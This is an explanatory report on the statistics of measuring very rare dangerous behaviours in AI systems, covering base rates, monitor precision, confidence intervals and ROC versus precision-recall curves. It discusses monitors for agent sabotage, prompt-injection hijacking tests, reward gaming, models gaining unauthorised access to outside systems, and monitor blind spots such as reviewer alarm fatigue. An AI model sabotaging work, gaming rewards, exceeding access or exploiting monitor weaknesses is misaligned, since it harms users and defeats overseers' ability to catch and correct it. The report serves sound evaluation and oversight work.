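# Measuring and reporting very rare dangerous behaviours in AI systems

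## What is being measured, and why does overall accuracy mislead?

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous behaviour before and after release. Some bad behaviours are common enough to show up in any ordinary test, but others may occur once in ten thousand or once in ten million uses and still matter, because a single case can do great harm. A model might give a user working help with a weapon, or commit what researchers call sabotage by secretly damaging the work it was supposed to do. To measure such behaviours, an evaluator has to estimate a very small rate from a limited number of trials, usually with imperfect ways of recognising a case. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with rare diseases, as do banks with fraud, and much of the method comes from them.

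People use phrases such as "failure rate" for two different quantities. One is how often the model shows the *target behaviour*, the dangerous act that evaluators have defined by a written rule before they start counting. The other is how often the *monitor*, a system that flags suspected cases so that someone can block or review them, catches the behaviour when it occurs. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who were using the company's coding assistant. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while an automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). These results are good evidence of how well dangerous commands are detected, but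 not of how often the assistant attempts them, since the experimenters planted exactly one per session.

### One million agent runs

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps by running commands and editing files, complete one million runs. Sabotage occurs in 100 of them. A monitor checks every run, and raises an alarm on 90% of the sabotage runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Every run then falls into one of four cells:

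| | Sabotage | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures are all divisions of one number in this table by another.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | sabotage runs ÷ all runs | 0.01% |
| Sensitivity (recall, detection rate) | sabotage runs with an alarm ÷ all sabotage runs | 90% |
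| False positive rate | harmless runs with an alarm ÷ all harmless runs | 1% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | sabotage runs with an alarm ÷ all alarms | 0.9% |

Prevalence describes the model in use, and the other three measures describe the monitor, though precision also depends on prevalence. Because the behaviour is so rare, fewer than one in a hundred alarms here is real.

In practice, nobody sees the whole table. The company would see only the 10,089 alarms, and if it took the alarm rate for the rate of sabotage, it would overestimate sabotage by a factor of about a hundred. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs, but many of them came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. Counts can also be too low. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts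 of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and reported three. A fourth turned up later in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

Before a model is released, there is no real use to measure, so evaluators construct trials. The *elicitation rate* is the share of trials in which a stated procedure produces the target behaviour, and it depends on the procedure as much as on the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5 scored 92% on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, so about 8% of its responses fell short. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

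Representative sampling can give much smaller numbers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew conversations uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and had a new model write the next reply, so that the share of bad replies would estimate prevalence directly. They then compared these estimates with traffic after release. One behaviour, which they call "calculator hacking" (a way of gaming the training reward), appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in real use, or about one in 2,800. The 8% and the 0.035% are rates of different behaviours, but even the rate of a single behaviour could differ this much between a hard test and ordinary traffic without contradiction.

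### Why accuracy favours a silent monitor

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The monitor in the example correctly classifies 90 sabotage runs and 989,901 harmless ones, so it is 99.0% accurate. A monitor that never raises an alarm misclassifies all 100 sabotage runs but correctly classifies all 999,900 harmless ones, so it is 99.99% accurate. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy would pick the second, even though it catches no sabotage.

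Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, state the general rule that if a share *p* of cases is positive, a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 − *p*. They are writing about hospital and consumer-finance data, where "rare" means between 1% and 15%. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million uses, the same classifier would have an accuracy of 99.99999%.

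It helps to write accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. When *p* is 0.0001, catching every sabotage run instead of none raises accuracy by only 0.01 of a percentage point, while a false positive rate of 1% lowers it by almost a full point. To be more accurate than a monitor that never raises an alarm, a monitor with 90% sensitivity would have to raise fewer than 90 false alarms in 999,900 harmless runs, or about one in eleven thousand.

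The calculation counts a missed sabotage run and a false alarm as one error each. If the two did equal harm, accuracy would rank the monitors correctly, and it would be right to switch the working one off. But the working monitor catches 90 sabotage runs and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 111 false alarms per catch, so it is the better choice if missing a sabotage run does more harm than 111 false alarms. That condition is easily met when a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes and a sabotage run could destroy a company's data.

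The ranking also depends on how much sabotage the test's designers include. On a set that is half sabotage and half harmless, the same working monitor would score 94.5% and the same silent monitor 50%.

Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published, as Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% without any study of the weather. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to assume that the two kinds of forecast were equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. In the terms used here, Finley caught 28 of 51 tornado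 periods, a sensitivity of 55%, and raised 72 false alarms in 2,752 quiet periods, a false positive rate of 2.6%. (The 51 is itself a count of reported tornadoes. Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory.)

The false alarm ratio is often confused with the false positive rate. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a reference page on forecast verification, gives a false alarm ratio of 72%, because 72 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. This ratio is one minus precision. The false positive rate divides the same 72 false alarms by the 2,752 quiet periods. In the running example, the false alarm ratio is 99.1% and the false positive rate is 1%. A reader who sees only "false alarm rate" cannot tell which one is meant.

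### From a rate to a number of events

A small rate means little until someone multiplies it by the amount of use. If each use shows the target behaviour with probability *p*, then *n* uses will contain *p* × *n* cases on average. The chance that at least one case occurs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* uses pass without one. Take the rate in the running example, one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs should contain 0.1 cases on average, and the chance of seeing any is 9.5%. Roughly nine evaluators in ten who ran that test would find nothing. In the million runs of real use the expected number is 100, and the chance of escaping without a single case is, for practical purposes, zero.

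AI developers are usually in this situation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Making the test prompts more realistic does not close that gap. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the problem for simulated deployments like OpenAI's, where the sample represents real use well but contains too few severe cases to estimate their rate precisely.

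The formula holds when the uses are independent draws from the same traffic. If one customer's faulty setup causes sabotage in a hundred runs at once, the long-run average can stay at one in 10,000 while most months have no cases and an occasional month has a hundred. Prevalence also doesn't determine the risk from sending a single prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues define the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. A prevalence of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, or that one prompt in 10,000 produces the behaviour every time and the rest never do. Fresh prompts from ordinary users would give the same counts in both cases. A user who sent one prompt 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in the first case, but in the second would see it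 every time or never. Real models seem to lie between these cases. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, including some that the model nearly always refuses, and that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

### What counts as one trial

Every rate has a *trial unit*, the thing that counts as one trial, and the same events give very different rates when the unit changes. For illustration, we can assume that the agent in the running example takes 50 actions per run on average, that each sabotage run contains two harmful actions, and that the million runs belong to 20,000 users, 80 of whom had at least one sabotage run.

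| Trial unit | Cases | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 200 | 50,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Agent run | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| User | 80 | 20,000 | 1 in 250 |

All three rates are correct, and the largest is a thousand times the smallest. A company that wanted to look safe would report actions.

OpenAI's mental-health figures show the effect in real data, although they count signs of distress in users, not misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate for users is seven times higher because affected users also send many messages without such signs, and each user counts once no matter how many of their messages show them. The Australian Psychological Society noted that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Comparing rates for users and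 messages works only if both use the same definition. For suicidal thinking, OpenAI's figure for users (0.15%) covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, but its figure for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit indicators, so the ratio between them has no clear meaning.

Security tests have the same ambiguity. In Anthropic's tests of whether hidden instructions on web pages could hijack Claude Opus 4.8, attackers made ten tries in each of 129 web environments. According to VentureBeat, the company reported both the share of tries that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. If ten of the 1,290 tries had succeeded, the rate per try would be 0.8%. The rate per environment would also be 0.8% if all ten were in one environment, but 7.8% if they were in ten different ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that researchers use "attack success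 rate" for quantities that differ in this way, and warns that a study can raise its reported rate just by changing how it combines attempts.

The unit matters for monitors as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the monitor in the 1,053-tester experiment wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the errors were independent, a session of 100 such actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Ending the session after each block would have made long tasks impractical, so Anthropic had the agent look for another route instead.

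### How far to trust a count

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 of the million runs at random, reads each one without error and finds a single case of sabotage. The natural estimate is one in 10,000, which happens to be right. But a sample of this size would also contain exactly one case about an eighth of the time if the true rate were one in 3,000, and about a sixth of the time if it were one in 50,000. A 95% *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The 95% means that if many evaluators drew their own samples and used the same method, about 95% or more of their intervals would contain the true rate.

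For one case in 10,000 runs, the standard exact method gives a confidence interval from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. For 100 cases in a million runs, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. For rare events, the interval's width relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of cases found, and hardly at all on the number of harmless runs. If no cases are found, the upper limit is still above zero.

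Anthropic's March 2026 results are a good example to apply this to because the company reported each rate with its own denominator. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a common approximation.

| What Anthropic measured | Trials | Reported rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
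| Synthetic data-theft attempts missed | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", corresponds to about nine misses, so the monitor's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. The synthetic result has a much narrower interval, but it comes from artificial attempts to steal data, and the two intervals do not overlap.

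These intervals account only for random sampling error, and they assume independent trials. Ten attacks on the same web environment provide less information than ten attacks on different environments, so an interval that treated all 1,290 attempts as independent would be too narrow. The intervals also don't correct for how the cases were selected. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the monitor also tends to miss those actions, its real miss rate is higher than 17% and could be above the interval's upper limit.

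## Why can most alarms from a good monitor be false?

In the running example, fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real, even though the monitor flags only 1% of harmless runs. There are 9,999 harmless runs for every sabotage run, so false alarms far outnumber real ones.

We can see the effect by keeping the monitor as it is and changing only the mix of runs that it checks. Each row here describes one million runs:

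| Prevalence | Sabotage runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced benchmark) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A developer who tested this monitor on the balanced benchmark could truthfully report that 98.9% of its alarms were correct, even though 99.1% of its alarms in real use would be wrong.

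The general calculation is Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the probability of a cause once some evidence of it has appeared. For prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The term *ps* is the share of all runs that are sabotage and set off an alarm, and (1 − *p*)*f* is the share that are harmless and set one off. In the running example, these are 0.00009 and 0.009999, so the precision is 0.9%.

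Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked the rule against real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector looked for the jumps in US stock-index futures prices that follow economic announcements, and they used official calendars to check which detections were real. Precision was 100% on the Federal Reserve's meeting days, as it had to be, because all of them had an announcement. It was 91% on the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, and 18% on a third set of dates, only about 10% of which had an inflation report. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two results would have given 95.5%. The detector had a high false positive rate of 36%, caused by a scaling mistake in its code. Testing on the meeting days could not reveal this, because false positives can occur only on days without an announcement.

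### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. A prevalence of one in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the monitor in the running example it is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, so an alarm is 90 times as likely on a sabotage run as on a harmless one. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

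odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alarm is strong evidence, but sabotage was so unlikely beforehand that the run is still probably harmless. If there is no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, which lowers the chance of sabotage from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the rarity of sabotage rather than from the monitor.

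For half the alarms to be real at this prevalence, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. With a sensitivity of 90%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. At that rate, the monitor would be as accurate as one that never raises an alarm. Better sensitivity would hardly help. Catching all 100 sabotage runs would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

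### From medical screening to intrusion detection

Doctors have long known this problem from screening, where they test many people who have no symptoms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Someone who tests positive has just under a 1% chance of being ill. People who expect a figure near 99% are confusing the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. This error, which ignores how rare the disease is, is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

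The same calculation applies when a language model searches news reports for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. Kucharski calculates in *Small hallucinations, big problems* that with an error rate of 1%, about ten of every eleven reported events would be false. One of his readers gave the example of HIV testing in the 1980s, when laboratories followed a sensitive test (ELISA) with another (Western blot) that weeded out the false positives. If two tests err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the running example, a second check with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise precision from 0.9% to 47%. But a second language model that flags the same harmless runs would raise precision much less.

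Axelsson wrote about intrusion detection, in which software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

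Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He set a target of 70% sensitivity at a false positive rate of one in 100,000 and compared published test results with it. Several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to the target.

### A limit on predicting rare violence

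US courts use risk scores when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges Bayes' rule to find how large a likelihood ratio a score would need for a target precision *α*:

required likelihood ratio = [*α* ÷ (1 − *α*)] × [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and 291 to be right nine times in ten. Published evaluations suggest that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6. For COMPAS, a widely studied commercial tool, Pollanen calculated 4.3 from public data on Broward County, Florida. Precision there was 47%, but with a broader definition of violent reoffending and a prevalence of 17.3%. At a prevalence of 3%, precision would be about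 12%, so courts would detain eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence, even if detention always prevented it.

Recalibrating the scores so that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies does not reduce the share of false alarms. It changes the probability attached to each score but leaves the same people above the cutoff, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Raising the cutoff can increase the ratio, but Pollanen argues that current tools would need a cutoff so high that they would flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

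The records used to calculate the scores can lower precision further. In one of Pollanen's illustrations, a tool has the same sensitivity in two groups with the same 3% rate of violence, but heavier policing has given harmless people in one group longer records. Precision is 64% in the less-policed group and 11% in the more-policed one.

One objection is that judges release the defendants they consider safer, so the rate of violence among all defendants may be higher than 3%. Pollanen replies that even at 6% a tool would need a ratio of about 16. The reply holds for the tools in question, but it doesn't extend to every monitor. The formula is a theorem and applies to any monitor, while the finding that current tools fall short of the required ratio is an empirical one about criminal records. The monitor in the running example has a ratio of 90, so its precision would be 74% at a prevalence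 of 3%. It fails at one in 10,000 because the required ratio there is 9,999. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million uses, the required ratio would be about ten million.

### PreAct-Bench and an assumed prevalence of 8%

Evaluations of AI monitors seldom make this conversion. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect attacks on AI agents or abnormal behaviour by them. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Some benchmarks do publish the rates a reader needs for the calculation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and a "false alarm rate", which this report calls the false positive rate. It also warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm human overseers.

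*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which does the conversion itself, tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent's plan will end in an unethical act before the act occurs. GPT-5-mini, a language model, wrote paired plans for the same tasks in fields such as academia and cybersecurity. One plan in each pair is ethical and the other has a hidden unethical aim. In one unethical plan, a professor introduces a central review of grades as quality control and later uses it to raise the marks of chosen students. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

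The main ranking uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. For seven monitors, the benchmark also gives the share of unethical plans they missed and their precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. The last column below gives approximate values calculated from those published figures using Bayes' rule.

| Monitor | F1 | Missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
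| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% | 0.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% | unknown |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 27% | 89% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 32% | 45% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 45% | 83% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 52% | 88% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% | 1.0% |

Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, has the highest F1 but the lowest precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has the second-highest precision but the lowest F1, and it misses most of the unethical plans. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has at least 70% precision, and none of the seven monitors qualifies.

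Part of this reversal comes from comparing two different measures, but prevalence also matters. The published figures imply that Gemma3-27B flagged about 14% of the ethical plans, which lowers its F1 only slightly when half the plans are unethical. If we recalculate F1 at a prevalence of 8%, Gemma3-27B drops from first place to last, with about 0.50, and GPT-5.4 leads with about 0.82. A ranking by precision alone would be the same at every prevalence, because it depends only on the likelihood ratios, but the gaps would change a great deal. On a balanced set, Gemma3-27B and gpt-oss-120B would have precisions of about 86% and 99%. At 8% prevalence these would fall to about 35% and 90%, and at one in 10,000 neither would exceed 1%.

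So the conclusion depends heavily on the 8% figure, which comes from studies of how often users send malicious queries. *PreAct-Bench* uses this figure as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. The rate of sabotage by AI agents could be hundreds of times lower. Monitors that look usable at 8% would then produce a hundred or more false alarms for every real one.

The 100% for GPT-5.4 means only that there were no false alarms in the test. Even if there were none in 1,000 harmless plans, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Precision would then be at least 95% at a prevalence of 8%, but it could be as low as 2% at a prevalence of one in 10,000. Abbasi and colleagues' detector also raised no false alarms, on 825 harmless sessions. Alongside its score, they reported a lower bound on precision of 77% at a prevalence of 2%.

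### Does low precision matter if review is cheap?

As the comparison with a silent monitor showed, 111 false alarms per catch can be a price worth paying. At five minutes each, the 10,089 alarms in the running example take about 840 hours to review, or a little over nine hours for each sabotage run caught. (The next section deals with how to set an alarm threshold when reviewers' time is limited.)

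Reviewing alarms takes more time per case caught as the behaviour becomes rarer. If sabotage occurred once in ten million runs, the same monitor would raise about 111,000 false alarms for each case it caught, and reviewing them would take one person more than four years of full-time work. That effort could still be worthwhile if the behaviour were help with a weapon capable of killing thousands. But Kucharski points out that constant human checking soon uses up the time that automation was meant to save.

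The more serious weakness is the assumption that reviewers will recognise a real case after a hundred false alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. His evidence was indirect, as he knew of no experiments in computer security. Research on the control rooms of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device long before half its alarms are false. He also cited old advice to burglars to try the alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

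Anthropic's experiment supports the same conclusion. Its 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among routine requests. They were approving requests in the course of their own work, so trained reviewers of alarms may do much better. But if reviewers in the running example recognised only half of the sabotage runs they saw, the company would stop 45 runs instead of 90, and finding each one would take twice as much reviewing. A company can measure the share its reviewers recognise by mixing known cases of sabotage in with the alarms.

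The answer also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only takes someone a few minutes of reading, but some systems automatically block the action or suspend the user's account, which harms people who did nothing wrong. In Pollanen's example, they go to jail. Pollanen proposes telling judges in risk reports that a "high violence risk" flag is correct about one time in nine, and does not rule out using the same scores for measures that leave people free. Similarly, an alarm with a precision of 0.9% is enough reason to read the transcript of an agent's run, but far from enough to conclude that the agent committed sabotage.

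### What to report when nobody knows the prevalence

Before release, and often after it, a developer doesn't know how common the target behaviour is. A single figure for precision then depends on a guess. The developer can instead report the sensitivity and the false positive rate, with the number of cases behind each, and calculate precision over the whole range of plausible prevalences. For the monitor in the running example:

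| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0009% | 111,111 |

It also helps to report the prevalence at which half the alarms would be real, which is one in 91 for this monitor. Readers who believe sabotage is rarer than that can then tell that most alarms will be false.

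Abbasi and colleagues report their results over a range of prevalences. One of their detectors has an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 7.6% when 2% of sessions are hijacked and 0.4% when 0.1% are.

Their results also show that precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions being monitored, which, like prevalence, can differ between a test and real use. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to tell apart from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard. The difference was larger for AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions from Meta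 that turns a language model into a monitor. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in another. Its precision at the same prevalence would be 32% by the first benchmark and 5.4% by the second. A developer who isn't sure what harmless traffic will look like should give a table for each plausible mix.

Sensitivity can change as well. Huang and colleagues' detector caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about two-thirds of the jobs and inflation reports, although they argue that sensitivity carries over between sets of cases in a way that precision does not. For monitors of AI agents in real use, sensitivity may not be known at all. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor of internal coding agents misses in open-ended traffic.

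Precision, by contrast, is easy to measure once a monitor is in use, because reviewers can check a random sample of its alarms without knowing the prevalence. If they checked 1,000 alarms from the monitor in the running example and found nine real cases, they could use the table to estimate a prevalence of around one in 10,000, provided the monitor was performing as it had in the test.

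## Which metrics and alarm thresholds suit rare events?

Most monitors give each run a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more sabotage but produces more false alarms. A monitor's *operating point* is the threshold in use and the resulting sensitivity and false positive rate.

The monitor in the running example catches 90% of sabotage runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. We can call it the sensitive monitor and compare it with a strict one, which catches only 60% of sabotage runs but flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. (They could even be the same monitor with two different thresholds.) In one million runs, of which 100 contain sabotage, they would perform as follows:

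| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage runs flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| Sabotage runs found in 200 reviews | about 2 | 60 |

The last row assumes that reviewers have time to read only 200 runs and recognise sabotage whenever they read it. They could read all 160 of the strict monitor's alarms and find 60 sabotage runs. If they read 200 of the sensitive monitor's 10,089 alarms at random, they would find about two. They would find more with the sensitive monitor than with the strict one only if they could read over 6,700 of its alarms.

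*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is the wrong way to make this choice. It solves the problem of the silent monitor, which scores only 50%, but it gives a percentage point of specificity (almost 10,000 harmless runs here) the same weight as a percentage point of sensitivity (one sabotage run). Using it therefore means treating one missed sabotage run as equal to 9,999 false alarms. A company might agree with that weighting, but it should choose it deliberately.

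F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, is higher for the strict monitor, but it doesn't count the harmless runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures by whether a model that gives the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors entirely or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

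### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Balanced accuracy and F1 each describe a monitor at a single threshold. Researchers often compare monitors across all thresholds using the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.0001 in the running example.

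Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argued that ROC curves can look too optimistic when negative cases are far more common than positive ones. A large increase in false alarms then barely changes the false positive rate but greatly reduces precision. They compared two rankings of 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. The first put more than half of the positives near the top and had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The second had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

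Such disagreements can occur only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the same is true of their precision-recall curves on the same data. They also warned against joining distant points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines. In one of their examples, straight lines gave an area under the curve of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

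Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the same case with simulations and real data in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In one test, they compared five programs that search for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes from a worm and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, about half that of a program with an AUROC of 0.772.

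The problem is worse for rarer behaviours. A monitor that gave its highest scores to 1,000 harmless runs and ranked all 100 sabotage runs immediately after them would have an AUROC of 0.999, but reviewing its 200 highest-scored runs would find no sabotage. If the strict monitor did no better than chance at ranking the 40 sabotage runs it misses, its AUROC would be only about 0.80, yet its first 160 alarms would contain 60 sabotage runs. AUPRC would correctly rank the strict monitor higher, at about 0.2 compared with 0.05.

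McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the AUPRC. They prove that when a negative case sits just above a positive one in the ranking, swapping them raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises the AUPRC more if they are near the top. In the running example, moving the highest-ranked sabotage run from second place to first raises the AUPRC by about 0.005. The rise is more than half a million times smaller when the 90th sabotage run moves from place 10,001 to 10,000.

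So the choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC when nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used, or when misses are very serious, because users will then set a low threshold and mistakes among low-scoring cases will matter. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly experiments.

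They also show that the AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Choosing changes by AUPRC mostly helped the first group, and in one version it made the ranking worse in the second. The results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar rates. A developer who tuned a monitor this way might improve it for coding agents but neglect ordinary chats, if sabotage was rarer there.

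McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the AUPRC is better for rare events, most of which cited no source that supports the claim. Of these papers, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most commonly cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall *curve* is more informative but never say that people should prefer the area under it.

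Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, add that the AUPRC cannot be compared between test sets with different prevalences. They varied the share of positives from 50% to 1% without changing the quality of their simulated classifiers. The AUROC stayed the same, but the AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting a random classifier's score from the AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not correct for this. A developer could therefore raise a monitor's AUPRC just by adding sabotage runs to the test.

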